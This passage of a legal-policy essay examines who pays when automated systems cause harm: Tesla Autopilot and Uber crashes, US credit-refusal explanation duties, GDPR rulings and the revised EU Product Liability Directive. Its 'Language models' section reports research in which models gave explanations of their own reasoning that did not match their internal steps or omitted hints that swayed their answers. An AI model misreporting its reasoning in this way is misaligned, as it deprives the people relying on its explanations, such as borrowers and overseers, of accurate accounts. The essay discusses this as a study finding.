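| limits it to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| removes the punishment | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| finds McGee solely to blame | $0 | $0 | $0 |

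Tesla also wants the court to revalue the losses at $69 million, which would cut its share to about $23 million. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support its appeal. A bill in Florida's senate to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can refile it.

### The moral crumple zone

In the podcast, Cummings said that Tesla had been able to dodge responsibility until then because "the driver was the scapegoat". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

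One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane while trying to fly it by hand. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when unreliable speed readings made that especially difficult.

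McGee fits this description only in part, because he had real control of the car. He chose to speed, he had a clear view of the junction, and his brakes worked. But he may not have had a realistic idea of when he needed to take over. Software that works on nearly every drive gives people little reason to keep watching, and the strikeouts suggest that McGee had stopped watching reliably long before April.

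### The Uber test car in Arizona

Elish's idea fits an earlier death better. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change made it harder to predict where she was going. It was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's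 distraction as the main cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The next year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

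Vasquez was partly to blame because she could have braked. But Uber had given her the job of watching the road for hours in a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and had then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't looking. A criminal court decides whether each defendant committed an offence and can't divide guilt between them by percentage. A careless act by one person is also much easier to prove than a crime spread across a company's decisions.

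Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. Even if Vasquez alone had been careless, Uber would probably have been vicariously liable as her employer. Blaming an employee therefore protects a company from prosecution far more than from damages, whereas blaming a customer, as Tesla tries to do, can protect it from both.

### What full responsibility would change

If Tesla bore full responsibility whenever Autopilot was on, it would owe Angulo and Benavides Leon's family the whole $129 million, even if the car had included all three missing features. It could try to recover part of that from McGee. Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay about $114 million less than under the actual judgment, but $86 million more than if the appeals court removed the punitive damages from that judgment.

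It is hard to decide when the rule should apply. A Tesla driver in Texas hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. It would be strange to make Tesla pay for that crash just because the software had been on beforehand. McGee, by contrast, pressed the accelerator only lightly, and the car was still steering until less than two seconds before the crash. A legislature would have to set the threshold somewhere between these two cases.

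Martin's argument doesn't require Tesla to bear full responsibility here either. McGee could see the road and stop the car, so on Martin's grid most of the responsibility is his, which is roughly what the jury found. Tesla keeps some because it designed a system that needed constant supervision and did too little to make sure drivers supervised it.

Shared fault, then, seems a fairer way to divide blame between Tesla and McGee than full responsibility, but it is much less fair to the couple beside the road. They did nothing wrong, yet under proportionate liability they bear whatever McGee can't pay. Joint and several liability would correct this by letting the plaintiffs collect the full $129 million from Tesla, less whatever McGee's settlement had already covered. Tesla would still owe nothing if a jury found its design and warnings sound. Tesla would object that it was paying for a stranger's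 recklessness, and that objection would be strong if its share of the fault were 3 percent instead of 33.

The argument for making Tesla cover the driver's share does not apply when the claim is for the driver's own injury or death. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother in the passenger seat. The terms are confidential, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If a jury had blamed both Tesla and the driver, it would have been reasonable to reduce the award for the driver's death by his share of the fault. The same reduction would not be justified for his brother, who, like the couple in Key Largo, was not driving.

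## Credit decisions: a duty to explain instead of a bill afterwards

The cases so far were about who should pay after somebody had lost a fare refund, a job, nursing care or a life. American lending law applies earlier. A lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, and it may not use software that makes this impossible for the decision. The main alternative to full responsibility is a law like this one, which forbids companies to make certain decisions in a way nobody can explain, whether or not the decisions are wrong.

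### The reasons a lender must give

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. Congress added it in 1976. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and borrowers to use the reasons to improve their finances or correct a mistake. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that an applicant scored too low or failed the lender's internal standards.

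The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and include every principal one. If the age of a car counted heavily, the letter must mention it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

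The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to opaque models and rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". If a model prevents a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, the lender may not use it. The bureau noted that when a second program works out likely reasons after the decision, its explanations only approximate the model. The lender must therefore be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret. A second circular addressed whether lenders using complex models can rely on ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) gives the answer as "in many circumstances, no".

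Under the duty to explain, a borrower who received no proper reasons for a refusal doesn't have to show that it was a mistake. Opacity usually makes a victim's case harder to prove, so this rule shifts that disadvantage to the lender.

### What still stands in late 2026

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, including one on algorithmic scores in hiring. The notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives only general reasons. The bureau wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance costs, and it was cutting back its enforcement. It also complained that much of its past guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but did not name the 2022 circular as an example. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

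The statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, a duty that never depended on the circulars. The commentary on factors "actually considered or scored" was also still in place in August 2026. A lender that can't identify those factors can't comply, so the 2022 conclusion seems to follow from the remaining rules. However, lenders that ignore it face less risk of enforcement by the bureau.

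Borrowers have also lost a protection. According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, the bureau issued a rule in April 2026 that removed disparate-impact liability, the basis of Mobley's case against Workday, from Regulation B, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued to overturn it, but the parties will file arguments until January 2027, and the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal.

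This makes the refusal letter more important, though it is a poor substitute. A woman who learns that her bank refused her because of "length of residence" can't tell that the same factor has excluded thousands of recent immigrants. States can still go further than the bureau. Colorado's new law will add disclosure duties in January 2027, and its rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

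### A drop-down menu in Massachusetts

Massachusetts used the federal duty to explain credit decisions in a settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations.

Earnest employees who turned down an application had to choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. At various times the menu left out factors that Earnest's models used, such as the applicant's type of degree and the rank of their school. If the true reason wasn't there, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee who couldn't see why the lending model had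 refused the applicant then had to work out the reason.

The lending model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard with factors and weights chosen by hand. Such a model is much easier to interpret than a neural network, yet borrowers allegedly still got the wrong reasons because nobody had updated the menu of reasons to match the model. Until 2017, one factor was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

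Under the settlement, Earnest must have "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models" when it decides on loans. It must also be able to check every reason it gives in a refusal letter, and it may no longer use the college default rate. These terms come close to banning opaque lending models, though they bind only one company. The $2.5 million goes to the state, and the attorney general can choose to pass some of it to consumers. The settlement doesn't require Earnest to compensate each person it wrongly turned down.

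### Three reasons in one letter

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies to borrow $15,000 for a van. The lender's scorecard has five factors and a pass mark of 300, and she scores 230. Under the bureau's commentary, the lender may choose the reasons for its letter by comparing her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

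| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Regularity of deposits | 15 | 35 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Late payments | 90 | 85 | none | 80 | none |
| Level of income | 75 | 70 | none | 70 | none |
| **Total** | **230** | **305** | | **290** | |

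The lender uses the first method and sends her this letter:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are: (1) proportion of available credit in use; (2) length of residence; (3) level of income.

The first reason is accurate, and she can act on it by paying down her credit cards. But even if that earns her the missing 40 points, she will have 270 and the lender will refuse her again. The lender didn't say in the letter how far she was from passing, and Regulation B doesn't require it to.

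The second reason is accurate but useless to her. She moved last year and can't speed up the calendar.

The third reason is false. Her income earned her more points than the average applicant gets. The problem was that her customers pay at irregular intervals, but the lender's menu of reasons had no entry for that, so an employee chose the closest one. She believes the letter and spends her weekends on one-off jobs. Her income rises, but her deposits become even less regular, so her score may well fall.

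Under the second method, length of residence would have come first and her use of credit third. If the lender listed only two reasons, it would have left out her use of credit, the one thing she could change quickly. Even with a scorecard anyone can read, the main reason for a refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. A more complex model has no column of points to read, and the effect of one factor may depend on all the others.

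If the plumber sues over the false reason, the Act lets her claim her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, though the lender can avoid liability for a clerical or electronic error if it had reasonable procedures to prevent one. Under a non-delegable duty, the lender would also be liable for mistakes by an outside firm that sends its letters, but the Act lets it escape that liability if it gave the firm accurate information in time and maintained reasonable safeguards.

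If all three reasons had been accurate, the lender would owe her nothing under this rule, even if she would have repaid the whole loan. Full responsibility could cover her loss, but only if the law counted a mistaken refusal as harm and she could show that the refusal was mistaken. An accurate letter would help her show this.

### When the score is the decision

European law requires companies to explain many automated decisions, not only those about lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand that a human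 step in and can contest the decision. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

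If that had been right, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case pointed out this gap, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

The Court of Justice closed it by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the South African law firm Michalsons. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from its customers' independent decisions, according to the National Law Review. The ruling relied on a finding that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. The Court then sent the case back to Germany to settle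 whether German law validly authorised such scoring.

This is one answer to the question raised by UnitedHealth's defence of how much influence a program needs before its output counts as the decision. The Court looked at what people did with the score, not at who had formal authority to overrule it. If UnitedHealth's doctors almost always followed nH Predict, the same reasoning would make the prediction the decision. But "almost all cases" is an easy example, and the Court didn't say whether following the score in 70 percent of cases would be enough.

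The payroll clerk would do better under this rule than in the United States, where the duty to give reasons covers credit but not jobs. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. If the employer used an automatic cut-off, her score of 41 would decide her application, and she could ask how the program had reached it. If the software firm had scored her only on the employer's instructions, the employer would normally have to answer, so it would need a licence that obliged the firm to help.

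### What a trade secret can hide

A dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month led the Court of Justice to explain how much a company has to disclose. An Austrian operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and a further dispute over enforcing that order reached the Court of Justice.

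According to the CJEU's press release *Automatikus hitelképesség-értékelés* (2025), the Court held in February 2025 that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It need not hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which the plumber would have found more useful than "length of residence".

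A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that a country may not pass a law that rules out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. If the same disclosure rule had applied in the Loomis case, the judge could have examined COMPAS without its developer having to publish the method.

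Both European cases were about secrecy. A judge can read a secret formula behind closed doors, but that doesn't help if the company's own engineers can't explain what the formula does. The GDPR doesn't expressly ban models that nobody can explain, but a company that uses one for automated decisions will struggle to describe the principles it "actually applied". People can claim compensation for damage that a breach of the GDPR causes them.

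### Whether a lender needs an opaque model

A duty to explain has little downside if transparent models work as well as opaque ones. If they don't, the duty may lead lenders to refuse more people who would have repaid. How well transparent models work also matters to Martin's argument, since she thought opacity would rarely be justified.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that opacity is usually avoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that when the data are meaningful facts, such as income or the number of missed payments, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Credit files contain this kind of data. They also leave out much of what makes people default, such as a future divorce or illness, and no model can recover that information. When data are limited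 in this way, many different models will predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

Rudin's team tested this in a 2018 contest that the credit-scoring company FICO helped to run. Entrants had to use records of about 10,000 people with home-equity credit lines to build a black box that predicted who would fall badly behind on payments, and then explain it. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin describe the contest in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). The team found that neural networks and simpler models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could have been chance. It therefore ignored the instructions and submitted a transparent model, which adds up small scores for groups of related factors.

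This is good evidence about ordinary credit files, but it comes from one dataset of modest size. A lender with a million applications a year might care about one percentage point, which is 10,000 decisions. A lender that also analyses every transaction in a customer's bank account may gain more from a complex model, because it has far more data. Under Rudin's proposed rule, companies could not use a black box for an important decision if an interpretable model performed as well, so a lender could keep a black box that performed better. That seems a fair test, provided the lender has to run the comparison and show someone the results.

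Rudin also criticises explanations that a second program produces after the fact. If the explanation always matched the model, the lender could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which ones. The CFPB gave much the same warning about approximations in 2022.

Kroll's claim that inscrutability is a fallacy goes further because it covers all software. He argues that people can understand any system by looking at what its makers designed it to do and how its outputs vary with its inputs. When outsiders can't do this, it is usually because someone with power over the system won't let them. Whoever deploys a system has also judged it fit for some purpose and can explain the basis for that judgment.

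This is persuasive as an argument about companies. A bank that can't explain one refusal can still explain why it bought the model, how it tested it and how often it is wrong. But the plumber wants to know why the bank refused her, and she can't learn that from the model's overall error rate. Kroll shows that a company can nearly always account for its choice of system, but not that it can always give the specific reasons that Regulation B requires.

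### Language models

The gap is widest for large language models, which a lender might use to read bank statements or an employer to read CVs. These models can readily write a fluent refusal letter, but research from 2025 casts doubt on whether the letter would contain the real reasons.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model got the sum right, but when asked how, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which did not match the steps the researchers had traced. Their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they could not have checked most explanations this way.

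*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by another Anthropic team, Chen and colleagues, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. If the hint had been a loan applicant's age, a lender reading the explanations that left it out would not have learned that age had changed the decision.

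Developers can build language models that are easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), they trained small models with nearly all internal connections set to zero, and could then identify the few connections that performed a simple task. Models and methods have both changed since these three studies, so the exact figures are dated. But a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to explain, and a lender would need reliable reasons for every refusal, not just a quarter of them.

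A lender can still run experiments, as Kroll would suggest. It could delete the overdraft fees from the plumber's bank statements and run the model again to see whether the result changes. This can produce the kind of explanation the Court of Justice had in mind. But the lender could change thousands of details, singly or together, and its tests won't show the effect of any change that nobody thinks to try.

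So opacity in a language model is largely unavoidable for now, but lenders don't have to let one decide on a loan. A lender could use the model only to pull facts out of the plumber's bank statements, such as her average monthly income and how regularly her customers pay. She could check those facts against the statements herself, and an ordinary scorecard could then make the decision. This is harder to do for the payroll clerk, because much of what an employer wants to learn from a CV doesn't reduce to a short list of facts. An employer that insisted on such a list might be able to explain its decision but end up with a worse shortlist.

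## The European Union: strict liability proposed, a fault rule dropped, product liability extended

European lenders must explain many automated refusals, but an explanation doesn't compensate someone who was refused by mistake. Since 2020, EU institutions have produced three proposals for who should pay when AI does harm. The European Parliament wanted companies that operate dangerous systems to pay even if they had been careful. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposed keeping the requirement to prove fault but making fault easier to prove, then dropped the proposal in 2025. Only the third proposal, a revision of the rules on defective products, has become law, and it takes effect on 9 December 2026.

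### Parliament's plan for companies that operate AI

The European Parliament generally can't introduce a law itself, but it can ask the European Commission to propose one. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is such a request, with a complete draft law attached. Parliament adopted the request by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft applied to two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as a hospital using a diagnostic tool, benefits from using a system and has some control over its risks. Diamantis proposes nearly the same test for treating a program as an employee. A backend operator continuously shapes the technology and supplies data and support, as a developer might. Parliament compared an operator to a car owner, who also controls something that can hurt other people.

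Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable. They could not have argued that they took every care or that the system acted autonomously. California's AB 316 rules out only the second of these arguments. The only general defence would have been force majeure, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake. Several operators of one system would have been jointly and severally liable. They could have divided the compensation among themselves according to how much control each had, but only after the victim had been paid in full. Any contract that limited the victim's rights would have been void.

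This is close to full responsibility, except that Parliament capped the payments. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The caps applied to each operation of a system, however many people it hurt. If a self-driving bus ran into a queue and injured ten people, each with losses of €500,000, they would have shared €2 million, or €200,000 each. In return, operators would have had to carry insurance, so there would probably have been money to pay claims. A cap makes that insurance easier to get, because insurers have little data on AI accidents and may refuse to cover unlimited claims.

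Strict liability would also have applied only to systems on an official list, which Parliament left blank. Parliament defined high risk as a potential for harm that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". That definition seems to fit delivery robots in a crowd better than credit-scoring systems.

Operators of all other systems would have been liable for fault, but courts would have presumed it. To avoid liability, an operator would have had to prove that it chose a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. This resembles the demanding form of fault liability that Martin's argument seems to support, though a company could have met the test without understanding any of its system's decisions.

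### The directive that kept fault

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead. A directive, unlike a regulation, generally takes effect only when each member state writes it into national law. The first directive revised the rules on defective products. The second, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It covered any type of damage and any defendant, including a company that merely used a system (Bertolini, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, 2025).

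The draft would have kept national definitions of fault mostly unchanged but made it easier for victims to prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems if the victim had already tried to get it. They would also have presumed part of the causal chain. Suppose an applicant proved that a developer had broken a legal duty to check its training data. If the bad data had probably influenced her score, the court would have presumed that it did. She would not have had to trace the influence through the program, but she would still have had to show that the score caused her loss.

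The presumption would have removed a step that opacity makes especially hard. But the victim had to prove a lot before it applied, and the company could then rebut it. Bertolini, a professor of private law who wrote the study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, expected courts to go back to familiar national rules. The study rates passing the draft unchanged as worse than dropping it, because a weak law might block a better one.

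Work on the draft paused while lawmakers finished the AI Act, the Union's 2024 safety law for AI. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended extending the draft to general-purpose AI and discussed adding some strict liability, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the draft, and later formally did so, according to Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability*.

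According to Bertolini, the Commission gave only broad reasons: caution, the danger of over-regulation, and the difficulty of getting member states to agree. Bertolini replies that liability rules cost a company nothing until it does harm, and that without a European rule each country will write its own. The point about national rules is strong, since Germany already has a law on automated driving. But companies do spend money on insurance and record-keeping before they do any harm, because victims may sue.

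The dispute has since revived. In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of Parliament were split over bringing such rules back. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member. European law has already covered exploding chargers since 1985. The withdrawn directive mattered more for harms such as discrimination, which product liability doesn't cover and the directive was meant to, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

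### Software as a product, and who counts as its manufacturer

The companion proposal became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products released before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

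The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them as the articles do, expressly includes AI systems. Programs already on sale stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or their own continued learning changes them substantially. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

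A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their name on it. The term also covers a company that develops a product for its own use. A bank's in-house lending program, which would hardly count as a product under American law, therefore becomes one in Europe when the bank starts using it. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor can be liable too if nobody can identify a responsible company in the Union and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

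A deployer that only licenses a system is not liable under these rules. It becomes a manufacturer if it modifies the system substantially, which usually means changing its performance or purpose in a way that the developer did not plan for and that makes the system more dangerous. A hospital that retrained an adult chest-scan tool to read children's scans would probably count as a manufacturer. Adjusting a setting that the developer provided would not be enough.

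Liability still depends on a defect, which here means that the product lacks the safety the public has a right to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The preamble comes very close to Martin's argument in saying that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour does harm.

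The directive's rules on shared fault are much harsher on manufacturers than Florida's. If the Tesla crash in the Florida Keys had happened in Europe with a car sold under the new directive, and a court had found Autopilot defective, Tesla would have owed compensation for the whole loss instead of a third of it. Carelessness by a third party, such as the driver, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. Only fault by the victim, or by someone for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce it. Tesla would also have found it harder to call the driver's inattention a misuse of the car, because under the preamble a product's foreseeable use includes a foreseeable lack of concentration.

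### Opacity as a reason to shift the burden of proof

Victims still start with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but under Article 9, a victim with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which may mean compiling new documents. Legal privilege still applies, so a company that runs its tests through lawyers might be able to withhold the results, as Workday did with its bias data.

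Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it should. The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including any requirement that the product be able to keep logs, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm, such as a lemonade bottle exploding. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage of the kind such a defect typically causes.

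Article 10(4) deals directly with opacity. If technical or scientific complexity leaves a victim facing "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the victim has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it. The preamble cites machine learning as an example of such complexity. Under the preamble, victims need not explain how an AI system works or why its features make their case hard to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

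The lawmakers justified this by pointing out that manufacturers know more about their products than injured people do. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also sees the directive as a response to victims' disadvantages in gathering evidence. This reason is good when a company is keeping a secret or the victim lacks expertise, but weaker when the developer's own engineers can't explain an output, because then neither side knows what caused it. Martin's argument works better in those cases because it rests on the developer's choice of an opaque design.

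The lawmakers chose not to put the entire burden on the company, although these reasons might seem to support doing so. A victim who can show only that a defect is possible will still lose.

### The remaining defences

Under Article 11, the manufacturer of a defective product can avoid liability by proving that it never released the product, or that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. It can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. This last defence is not available if the cause was software still under the manufacturer's control, which includes software it can update, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe.

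The development-risk defence matters most for opaque systems. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product or while the product was still under its control. Tesla's argument that few cars had driver-facing cameras in 2019 would not be enough, because the test depends on scientific and technical knowledge, not industry practice.

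Still, this defence could bring back part of the unforeseeability excuse that full responsibility excludes. A developer might argue that no known method could have revealed how its system would behave in a rare situation. The victim could reply that ordinary testing often reveals a defect that nobody can explain, and could cite the preamble's passage on unexpected behaviour. It isn't clear how courts will reconcile that passage with the defence.

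Companies cannot limit their liability to victims by contract, and member states cannot cap it by law. Companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, and one that pays can seek reimbursement from the others. But a business customer that builds a small firm's software into its own product may agree in advance to waive this right against that firm.

### Which countries have adopted it

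Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. The lawyers knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany appears to have met the deadline. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the country's new rules would cover apps and AI systems from the 9th. Austria has not met it, since its government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). When a country is late, victims generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

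### A missed tumour

A bus driver in Vilnius has a chest scan in the autumn of 2027. The hospital uses an online diagnostic tool that came on the market that spring. The tool scores each scan from 0 to 100, and a radiologist reads only those above 30. The driver's scores 12. Fourteen months later another hospital finds a large tumour, which is also visible on the old scan. The delay costs him €180,000 in lost earnings and extra care.

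The tool is a product, its developer is the manufacturer, and the worsening of the driver's illness is a personal injury. It is harder to show that the tool is defective. Bertolini argues that the directive is about safety, and that a program that misses a lesion performs badly but isn't unsafe. On that view, the driver could claim if the scanner had given him an electric shock, but not for the missed tumour. The best reply is that when a product exists to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to do so. The directive's preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a cancer-screening tool seems similar enough. The driver's whole claim depends on this question, and no court has yet ruled on it.

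No one can say why the tool gave this scan a 12, and this one miss doesn't prove a defect, because even a good tool misses some tumours. His lawyer shows the court the old scan and a radiologist's opinion of it, which makes the claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to disclose its test results. The tool missed 6 percent of tumours of this size on most scanners, but 5 out of 25, or 20 percent, on the older scanner that the hospital used. The developer had marketed the tool for both.

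If the tool had worked equally well on the older scanner, it would have missed 6 tumours in every 100 instead of 20. The weakness therefore accounts for 14 of every 20 misses, so there is a 70 percent chance that it caused the tool to miss his, assuming his tumour was typical. A court that demands a high degree of probability might reject the claim on this evidence. Under Article 10(4) he only needs to show that the link is likely, and although the directive doesn't define "likely", 70 percent should be enough. If the tool had missed 10 percent on the older scanner, the same calculation would have given 40 percent, and he might well have lost.

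The developer suspects that the sample of 25 was unlucky, so it tests the tool on 500 more tumours from the older scanner. The tool misses 18 percent of them. This lowers the chance to about two thirds, which isn't enough to rebut the presumption. The development-risk defence also fails, because the same test before release would have exposed the problem.

An oncologist confirms that earlier treatment would have prevented the losses. The developer then blames the hospital for letting low scores go unread. This may help the developer recover some of the money from the hospital, but it still owes the driver the full €180,000, plus whatever Lithuanian law allows for pain and suffering. The driver's claim against the hospital would depend on ordinary national law, since the hospital did not make the tool.

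### A refused loan

A translator in Zagreb applies to her bank for a five-year loan of €20,000 at 6 percent interest to renovate her flat. The bank licenses an opaque scoring program, which mixes up her records with those of someone who has defaulted, so the bank rejects her application. She borrows from another lender at 11 percent and pays about €2,900 more in interest.

This program is also a product, and it is obviously faulty. But the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Extra interest is pure economic loss, so her claim fails regardless of any defect. The disclosure rule and the presumptions don't help her, because they apply only to claims for those kinds of harm. Her claim would also fail if the program had marked her down for her ethnic origin, because according to the preamble, neither discrimination nor a violation of privacy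 should by itself trigger liability under the directive.

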